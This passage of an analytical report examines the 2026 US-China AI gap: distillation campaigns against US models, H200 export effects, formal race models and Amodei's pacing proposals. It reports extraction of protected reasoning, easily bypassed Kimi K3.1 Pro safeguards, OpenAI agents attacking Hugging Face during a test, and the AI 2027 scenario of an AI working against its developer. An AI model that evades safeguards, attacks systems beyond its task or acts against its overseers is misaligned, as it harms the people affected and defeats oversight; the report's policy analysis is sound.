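| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

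An exchange does not necessarily become training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

The timing of this collection fits the model releases better than the timing of the H200 deliveries does. Anthropic traces Alibaba's collection to Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Moonshot's exchanges began at least two months before K3 came out. Anthropic also found that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu set hacking challenges for another US company's best model to learn from its solutions. GLM-5.3 then became the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index. Learning from those solutions could explain part of the narrowing in cybersecurity, where the evidence that the gap narrowed is clearest.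 But most of the September figures postdate DeepSeek V4, so they are weak evidence about that model.

OpenAI made a similar allegation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It said that, starting in the first week of July, the operators had got its models to reproduce their protected reasoning without breaking its encryption. Downing (2026) reports in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* that OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts and linked the core of the campaign to Moonshot. The campaign probably started too late to help K3 much, but K3.1 Pro was still three months away.

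Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI did not offer hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. Anthropic describes its methods and says it has high confidence in its attributions, but outsiders can't check its account records. Both companies compete with the labs they accuse, and Anthropic has long supported export controls. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story Internazionale published as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Still, the two companies describe similar methods, so at least some of what they allege probably happened.

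### How much does distillation help?

Epoch AI thinks distillation could let a laboratory get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, though it calls the evidence patchy. If distillation lets a laboratory do four times as much with each chip, a tenfold gap in computing power would be effectively 2.5-fold. The benefit would vary by task. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%, but only 62.1% on graduate science questions, against R1's 71.5%.

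Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, is more sceptical. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his response to the February findings on Interconnects, he estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That could meaningfully improve a model, since Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage. But copying a strong model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, and working out how to use them is itself a research problem. Lambert concludes that distillation is not crucial and that its effect would be hard to express as months of lag.

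Lambert's better argument, in *How distillation is used today*, is that distillation contributes less to the final result as reinforcement learning contributes more. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its own successes and failures. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power at this stage, and a laboratory can't replace them with another model's answers. Distillation's main remaining role is to give a model its first examples in a new field.

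Lambert also thought that Fable 5 came out too late to have been used to train Kimi K3, although Kratsios had named Anthropic's Fable as its source. Anthropic's September report supports Lambert on the timing, because it describes the campaigns it attributed to Chinese laboratories as aimed at Anthropic's Opus models. But it undermines his claim that DeepSeek had collected too little to matter, because DeepSeek made 80 times as many requests in two weeks of July as Anthropic had reported in February.

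A more direct test of whether distillation matters came in November, after US companies had made their models harder to copy. Z.ai missed its target of releasing GLM-5.5 that month, partly because of the new safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026) says another source told Reuters that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had started distilling models from Google and Meta. These delays suggest that distillation had been helping both companies. However, Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts only a temporary setback, which would hurt independent laboratories most because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

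Distillation also makes it harder to judge export controls by the size of the gap. Anthropic argues that fast Chinese progress does not prove the controls have failed, because much of it depends on US models and large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Lambert describes distillation as a way to get more computing power without owning chips, because the American company's hardware generates the data. Each is right about a different stage, since a laboratory can get its data from an American company's chips but must still own or rent chips to train on it. The controls may therefore slow Chinese developers even if the measured gap remains short.

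### What Chinese developers say

Several leading Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to less training computation than the leading closed models had. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used up most of the team's computing power, and gave a Chinese company at most a 20% chance of overtaking the top US laboratories within three to five years. Epoch AI quotes Zhipu's Tang Jie as saying that the gap might be "actually widening".

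These people have mixed motives. Blaming a chip shortage is a flattering way to explain a weaker model, and it supports a request to Beijing for more Nvidia imports. But saying publicly that the controls hurt gives Washington a reason to keep them and contradicts Chinese regulators who think domestic chips are good enough. The companies' behavior is better evidence. They have rented chips abroad at some legal risk, ordered millions of weaker Nvidia cards and, in Moonshot's case, turned away subscribers.

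The most specific statement is Moonshot's November 2026 forecast. The company usually leaves six months between major releases, and it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people who spoke to Reuters, as cited by The Business Times. Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027.

Averaged over time, a company's lag is its lag on release day plus half the interval between releases. Doubling the interval from six months to twelve adds

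12/2 − 6/2 = 3 months

to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model comes as close to the frontier as before. China's overall lag would grow by less, because other laboratories would release models in between. Z.ai, for example, has partly switched on a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, though Reuters' sources say the new US rule could delay GLM-5.5 as well.

The forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, which may not happen, because BIS reviews licences case by case and Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe. The forecast's sources are unnamed, and a company that expects to release a model late has a reason to blame the rules. Still, the forecast is the clearest indication so far that overseas chips, far more than licensed imports, were keeping a leading Chinese developer close to the frontier.

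### What would full H200 deliveries have done?

When BIS published the January 2026 rule, analysts expected large effects. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, put the export limit at about 890,000 chips and concluded that they would "seriously boost Chinese frontier AI capabilities". The Institute for Progress put the limit at up to one million chips, which would have four times the total computing power of the chips China could make that year. Under Epoch's later, higher estimate of Huawei's output, the two totals would be about equal.

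Neither figure is in months. One model does convert computing power into months of lag, although it deals with a different question. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) asks how long a leading country could pause AI development before a rival caught up. It assumes that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so four times as many chips make research twice as fast. If the rival can't copy the leader, the leader's safety margin depends only on

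(1 − e^(−γL)) / κ,

where L is the lead in months, κ is the rival's research speed relative to the leader's, and γ is the monthly growth rate of the leader's research capacity. A lead of 11.6 months over a rival with equal computing power is as good as 7.3 months over a rival with half as much, or 4.9 months over one with a quarter. These figures imply a γ of about 0.058, which means that research capacity doubles every year.

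If all 879,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 were as fast as the H200 and had reached China, they would have increased its stock of about 2 million H100-equivalents by a factor of 1.44, and its research speed by √1.44 = 1.2. Starting from a US lead of four months, the lead L′ that would have kept the margin the same is given by

1 − e^(−0.058 × L′) = 1.2 × (1 − e^(−0.058 × 4)),

so L′ is about 4.9 months. On this model, full deliveries were worth roughly one month of the US lead. With an initial lead of eight months, they were worth about two.

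A cruder method gives a larger estimate. World computing capacity grows by a factor of 2.6 each year, and at that rate a country needs 4.6 months to increase its stock by a factor of 1.44. The gain would be a full 4.6 months only if models improved through computing power alone, so this figure is closer to an upper limit. The table applies both methods to the chips that arrived and to those that could have arrived.

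| H200-class chips added to China's stock | Square-root model, four-month lead | Months of computing growth |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000–80,000 (delivered) | 1–3 days | 1–2 weeks |
| 600,000 (reportedly in Hong Kong) | 3 weeks | 3.3 months |
| 879,000 (approved by May 2026) | 4 weeks | 4.6 months |
| 2 million (expected Chinese demand without limits) | 2 months | 8.7 months |

The loosened controls changed the gap by at most a couple of weeks, which is too little for any existing benchmark to detect. If China had imported all the chips that Washington allowed, the change would have been between one month and nearly five, which is large compared with a gap of about four months. Beijing's import restrictions account for most of the difference between the actual and potential effects.

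These figures are rough. They assume that Chinese firms would have used the new chips like their existing ones, and that no company would have bought fewer smuggled chips or rented fewer chips as a result. They also ignore copying, which makes a rival's own chips matter less. In one scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind keeps pace mainly by copying, and its own research is worth only 1.7% of the leader's computing power.

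The larger effect could still happen. If the 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong exist and Beijing allows them into the mainland early in 2027, Chinese labs could release models trained on them by that summer.

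## What do formal models of technology races say about the size of a lead?

In the best-known formal model, a developer with a bigger lead can be more careful without falling behind, so closing the gap raises the risk of disaster. In later models, closing the gap can make the race safer if the trailing side is very hostile and has a fair chance of winning with technology it barely understands. The assumptions behind all of these models only partly fit the United States and China.

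### Lead divided by enmity

The basic model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

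Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, the team's dislike of a rival's victory. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It compares two options:

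- overtaking, which is worth about s − Δ, its chance of a safe success;
- letting the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e).

Overtaking pays if s − Δ > s × (1 − e), or s > Δ/e. The leader's best choice is therefore the highest safety that doesn't tempt the laggard,

s = Δ/e, with a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and it also agrees with their average risk. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, so the average lead between two teams is μ/3. They put the average risk of disaster at 1 − μ/(3e) if μ is less than e.

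| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

With enmity at 0.25, any lead beyond 0.25 adds nothing to safety. Raising enmity to 1 means that every increase in the lead adds some safety, but safety rises more slowly than it did below that limit.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the trailing team's enmity. If the United States leads, the relevant enmity is China's, meaning how bad it would consider an American victory.

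Below its maximum, safety is proportional to the lead, so losing a quarter of the lead reduces safety by a quarter. By the previous section's estimates, the H200s that reached China shortened the United States' four-month lead by between a day and two weeks, or about 1% to 12%. Full deliveries would have shortened it by at least a month, or a quarter.

Nobody knows how many months of delay total safety requires, which we would need to know to turn this into a risk. If the delay is 12 months and enmity is 0.8, a four-month lead allows a safety level of 4 ÷ (12 × 0.8) ≈ 0.42, and losing a month of that lead lowers the safety level to 0.31. If the delay is only three months, the leader needs a lead of 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 months to be completely safe, so a four-month lead is still enough after losing a month.

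### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more can make a race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two teams. A high μ means differences in ability tend to outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting safety.

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
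| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that can't tell whether it is close to a rival has less reason to take risks. Either of the other two cases can be the safer one. If everyone knows all the teams' capabilities, a close race is dangerous even if both teams are very capable. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too.

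Adding teams generally raises the risk. With public capabilities and both enmity and μ set to 1, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five, because the runner-up tends to be closer behind. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal, because extra teams then make it less likely that a weak, reckless team wins.

### Adding luck

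In this model the higher score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that rule with a probability. A country whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 5, and more than 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches lead divided by enmity again. As m falls towards zero, cutting corners hardly improves anyone's chances, both sides choose total safety, and the size of the lead stops mattering.

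Decisive races are usually more dangerous. Luck also weakens the warning that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge, because this is true only when decisiveness is high. In one example, public knowledge becomes riskier when decisiveness (m) reaches about 6.

Nobody can measure m directly, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as developers become more certain about how to succeed. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast their remaining work fairly well, and speed began to take priority over safety. If governments come to believe that more computing power predictably produces better AI, a lead in chips will matter more.

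### When catching up makes a race safer

A trailing country that gains ground may also learn to use the technology more safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) includes this effect in a model of a race between two countries that move up three levels of knowledge at random times. At the third level, the technology is completely safe. In each period, a country can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

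A country at the first level has no safer version to fall back on. If it deploys, it runs the full risk of disaster. Once it reaches the second level, it can deploy something equally powerful at a lower risk, δ₁. The result depends on its enmity e, on the same scale as before, and on p, the chance that deploying the basic version ends the race in either victory or disaster:

- If e × p is at most 2δ₁, nobody deploys early, and there is no risk whether the countries are tied or not.
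- If e × p is higher but below a second threshold, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and then both countries deploy. Closing the gap raises the risk.
- Above the second threshold, the laggard gambles while it is still behind. Closing the gap lowers the risk.

For example, if δ₁ is 1% and p is 13%, nobody deploys early when enmity is below 0.02 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 0.15. Stafford and colleagues prove the pattern for certain ranges of risk and rates of progress, and they find it fairly widely in numerical tests. They caution against using it as a general argument for helping a laggard, and note that reducing enmity never raises the risk in their model.

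I am cautious about applying the third case to chip sales. In the model, a country catches up by learning, and that learning also makes deployment safer. A Chinese laboratory that catches up through extra chips or distillation may gain the capability without that learning.

In the same model, safety research can raise the overall danger by making deployment more attractive. In one example, the laggard refuses to deploy if its technology carries more than about a 17% risk of disaster, but deploys if research brings the risk just below that figure.

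### Models from 2025 and 2026

More recent work asks when countries would stop racing altogether. In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, each of two countries either pauses work on superintelligence or races, and a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. C is the cost of that catastrophe, measured against a safe victory worth 1. If losing is worth nothing and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, a country whose rival pauses will pause too if

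C ≥ 5.2 × (the rival's chance of winning when both pause) − 1.

A similar formula, with 19.7 in place of 5.2, gives the cost at which a country pauses even if its rival races. The table compares a level race with one in which the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause.

| Lowest C at which a country pauses | Either country in a level race | Clear leader | Clear laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
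| If the rival pauses | 1.6 | Pauses at any cost | 3.6 |
| If the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Suppose C is 2. In a level race, there are two stable outcomes. Either both countries pause, with no risk, or both race, with a 15% risk. If one country is clearly ahead, it pauses and the other races. The country that is behind then wins about 38% of the time, which makes the risk about 6%. A clear lead therefore prevents the outcome in which both race, but also the risk-free one in which both pause.

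A leader can sometimes do better by giving up its lead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety advances at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. If the danger is high enough, the leader can do best by pausing until its rival draws level, after which both advance no faster than safety does. If the danger is low, both race. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can sustain itself, and a leader that slows down gains only if its rival then slows too. In one such case, slowing down against a rival that always races gives the leader a payoff of 0.340, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

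*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, neither side has a lead, and the harm from a catastrophe, however enormous, doesn't slow the race because a country suffers it whether it deploys first or waits. This result holds only if the danger is the same whatever a country does, and a cautious leader would change that danger. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* also treats the rivals as equals but, according to Tan, finds that restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the benefit of going first.

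Evidence on how people behave in such games is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants playing in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps but carried a growing risk of a setback for that player alone. If both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. If the player in front had just played unsafe and the opponent safe, a bigger lead slightly raised those odds.

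This is weak support for the idea that leads make people careful. The preregistered hypotheses, which were about the level of risk and players' attitudes to it, failed. The result about leads comes from a later exploratory analysis, and it was barely statistically significant in one version of that analysis and not significant in another. The clearest finding was that players copied their opponents' unsafe choices.

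### Do the assumptions fit the United States and China?

Most of these models end when one side wins, but real AI companies keep releasing new systems, and a Chinese laboratory that comes second can still cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a version in which the loser's precautions also count. If they count as much as the winner's and enmity is 0.9, safety falls by 45% when neither side knows its own capability, because each side benefits less from its own care. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if the race continues after the first success. They also cite *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which challenges the assumption that the winner gains a decisive advantage. In Armstrong's terms, a smaller prize means less enmity, so a smaller lead is enough.

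Estimates of the American lead in 2026 ranged from two to eight months and covered only released AI models. In Fudenberg and Koh's formal model, hidden AI models make restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can sustain joint restraint only if the delay between building an AI model and deploying it is short enough.

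Armstrong and colleagues subtract one unit of capability for each unit of safety. If some safety work also makes models more useful, a given lead allows more safety than their formula implies. None of this shows that a real leader would use its lead for safety.

The assumption that each country is one team fits worst. In October 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic tied for first place on Epoch's index, so the leading American company's closest rival was also American. Armstrong's derivation still works with several rivals if each has its own enmity, and the smallest ratio of lead to enmity then limits the leader's safety. For example, if an American rival trails by 0.05 with an enmity of 0.1, it limits the leader's safety to 0.5. A Chinese rival that trails by 0.3 with an enmity of 0.9 limits it to 0.33, so the Chinese rival sets the limit even though it is further behind. If the Chinese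 rival's enmity were 0.5, its limit would be 0.6, and a slightly smaller Chinese gap would make no difference because the American rival's limit would still be lower.

Competition within one country can be dangerous even without a foreign rival. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms moves spending from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates three laboratories going from AI that automates programming research to AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. The laboratories take 18 months when racing and 69 months under a common rule on research spending, which lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario, so only the contrast means much. The result creates a problem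 for American policy, because *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that slowing down at home can raise global risk if it lets the foreign follower catch up when AI is already very capable.

The basic models leave out attacks on a rival's data centres and deals between countries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research. When the prize is large, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap is of intermediate size. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that an agreement between equals holds only if a country that breaks it would need a long lead to win, because the other side then has time to respond.

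## Would a large US lead leave time for safety work?

A large lead would give US developers time for safety work, but only if they chose to use it that way. The lead they had in late 2026 was short, and would have covered one or two of the waiting periods that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to impose between generations of AI models. A lead also delays the day when anyone can download a model with dangerous abilities, even if the leader doesn't slow down.

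### The argument

The case for a lead as a source of time has four steps:

1. Developers can do some safety work only on a dangerous model, or on one nearly as capable.
2. The work takes months or years.
3. A developer with a close rival can't stop that long without falling behind.
4. A developer with a long lead can stop at the most dangerous point, do the work and still finish first.

Chip controls come in because they are supposed to lengthen the lead.

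Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country well ahead in AI could give up part of its lead to work on alignment problems. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year or less, so that new alignment problems would appear faster than people could study them. He thought the difference between a lead of a year or two and one of a month or two would matter a great deal.

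*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, illustrates the argument with a story. A fictional American company finds signs that its newest AI is working against it, while a Chinese rival that stole an earlier model is about two months behind. In one ending, the company carries on, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the company shuts the AI down, brings in outside researchers and rebuilds from an older model whose reasoning people can read. The US government gives it other American companies' chips, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The two-month lead is enough for the company to do this work and stay ahead only because it gets those chips and the researchers solve the problem quickly. The AI Futures Project warned that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions.

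### How Amodei's position changed

Amodei has supported chip controls throughout, but at first for a different reason. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that China might take a commanding military lead if it could get millions of chips by 2026 or 2027. If it couldn't, he wrote, only the United States and its allies would for a while have AI smarter than almost all humans, and they might turn that into a lasting advantage. The essay does not mention time for safety work.

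Amodei gave that reason three months later, in an essay on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He called export controls a "security buffer". He thought well-enforced controls could give the US a lead of one or two years, and that this lead might determine whether developers could reliably detect a model's hidden faults before building the most powerful systems. If both countries reached such systems at the same time, he expected any slowdown to be essentially impossible.

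Amodei repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracies could "spend" such a buffer on being more careful, but called stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that export controls and transparency laws were not enough. By September he wanted companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

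In the September essay, Amodei also explains why he had seen little point in a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. If he is right, a country would gain much more from using a month of its lead for safety work late in the race than early on.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, still rejects a pause, partly because Amodei does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. It proposes a law with five elements, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI.

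### How many waits would the lead cover?

The speed limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. It could still sell the model or use it for safety research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

The table divides several estimates of the US lead by the length of the wait and counts only complete waits.

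| Estimate of the lead | Length | 14-day waits | 60-day waits | 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the day Moonshot published its weights | 64 days | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Rough figure for the second half of 2026 | 4 months | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| Lead that Anthropic thinks possible by 2028 | 12–24 months | 26–52 | 6–12 | 4–8 |

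The last row comes from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May. It assumes that Washington tightens the chip controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling US models.

How many waits a leader needs depends on how many generations of models remain before AI becomes critically dangerous. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes six. In total that makes

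- 6 × 14 = 84 days at Anthropic's current setting;
- 6 × 60 = 360 days, or 6 × 90 = 540 days, under the proposed law.

By this count, the US lead in late 2026 would be just about long enough for Anthropic's experiment, but the law would require a lead as long as the one Anthropic hopes for.

Adding up the waits exaggerates the delay, because a company keeps doing research with its older models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a co-author of *AI 2027*, estimates the actual delay with a model of AI progress. Lifland assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small.

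| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. If China did not slow down and the gap otherwise stayed the same, a US lead of four months would become anything from a half-month lead to a one-month lag. A lead of eight months would shrink to between three and four and a half months.

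Slower American releases might slow China down too. *America First*, a post that its author calls speculation, points out that they would hold back other countries' models if those depend heavily on the publicly available abilities of US models. The distillation campaigns of 2026 make this plausible, but nobody has measured how strong the dependence is. A waiting period would lose this advantage if companies could sell the new model straight away, because Chinese developers could start distilling it while its maker waited.

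The H200s that reached China under the 2025 loosening shortened the US lead by at most two weeks, about the length of one of Anthropic's waits. Full deliveries would have shortened it by between one month and nearly five, equal to between half of a 60-day wait and more than two such waits.

### Rivals at home

A leading company can delay for safety work only as long as its lead over its nearest rival lasts. OpenAI and Anthropic were level in October 2026, so neither had time to delay, however far behind China was. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the danger on this contest for customers and investors, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning it. Amodei had shared the worry, and in a footnote to the interpretability essay he compared slowing companies down to "trying to stop a freight train with your toe".

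Amodei's answer is a rule that binds every US developer at once. If they all wait 60 days, none of them gains on the others, and the lead over China again limits how long they can wait. Major developers backed his September call, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, while policymakers' reactions were mixed. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without the government's help. For now, Anthropic's choice of 14 days shows roughly how much time a company will give up on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, interprets the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors in Anthropic, which had gone public that month.

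### Would a leader slow down at all?

A government that is ahead may prefer to extend its lead rather than use it for safety work. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who had posted that week about the importance of winning. Amodei's first argument for the controls also gives a government reason to keep racing, because if a temporary lead could grow into a lasting one, time spent on safety would delay that growth.

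Anthropic has partly replied by example, delaying the first stage of training its next model from November to January and letting outside evaluators work inside the company. But Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and so pushing its competitors to race too.

The timing of Anthropic's change of course doesn't fit well with the idea that a lead produces caution. In January 2026, when China was about eight months behind, Amodei thought substantial slowing was out of the question. By late November the measured gap was down to two or three months, and his company was slowing down. An alarming incident and faster progress had changed his mind despite the shrinking lead. One company is little evidence, and with a longer lead it might have slowed down for more than 14 days. Mowshowitz reports and shares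 Amodei's view that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

### Stolen weights

A lead in models can disappear overnight if someone copies the weights. Aschenbrenner thought the worst danger was that China might steal a model that can do AI research just as such models begin to speed up progress. Delaying the next model to do safety work makes this danger somewhat worse, because the world's most valuable model stays on a company's servers for longer before the company replaces it.

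Time also lets a company improve its defences. Anthropic said the delay to its next model had let it move staff to security and monitoring, and they had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A thief also needs chips to run copies of the model. China has far less computing power than the United States, so it would do less research with a stolen model. Export controls therefore protect part of the lead even after a theft, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. They protect less against misuse, because a cyberattack or help with a weapon takes far fewer copies than a research programme.

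### How much time is enough?

Estimates of how long safety work needs range from a few months to many years. In September 2026 Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. In April 2025 he had expected interpretability to become a reliable test of very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, although Anthropic was aiming to have a method by 2027 that caught most problems. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any lead the United States has. Häggström wants AI development to stop, comparing it to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

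If Lifland is right, a US lead alone can't provide the time needed for safety work. He would pause AI research now and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, falling back on the lead only if the talks failed. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that China would accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place.

A short delay can still be useful despite uncertainty about the total. Amodei argues that each advance in interpretability improves the odds a little, so even a few months of work on a powerful model would help. The value of those months depends on how developers use them. Fixing 18,000 security issues makes theft and sabotage harder, but doesn't show whether a model is trustworthy. A delay may also gain little time. In Lifland's model, postponing the training run by six weeks holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest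 of Anthropic's research continues.

### Are trailing developers less careful?

The other argument for a lead is that trailing companies might take fewer precautions, so it is safer if they reach each level of capability later. Anthropic's policy paper makes this argument about China, reporting that by 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites CAISI's finding that a DeepSeek model from May 2025 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US models.

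Chinese companies have made formal safety promises. Zhipu signed the commitments that governments and AI companies agreed to in Seoul in May 2024, under which developers set limits on the severe risks they will accept. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments that included safety testing. Anthropic's count suggests that few of them had shown their results a year later. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them, but CAISI's test doesn't rely on Anthropic's claims.

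By late 2026 the evidence was more mixed. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) found that Moonshot's model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but that its safeguards were easy to defeat in every area tested. Refusals also protect less in an open-weight model, because users can train them away.

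Moonshot went further with hacking. It kept cyberattack material out of K3.1 Pro's training before it published the weights, which makes the model less capable instead of merely less willing. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The removal therefore cancelled

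(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17%

of the improvement, and the published model was still about two and a half times as good as K3.

In July, UK AISI and CAISI had also tested K3's ability to turn software flaws into attacks. K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Moonshot's own test gave K3 33%, which suggests that the two tests were similar. If so, K3.1 Pro, even after the cut, was better at this in October than the best US models had been in July. Anyone could download it from 4 November.

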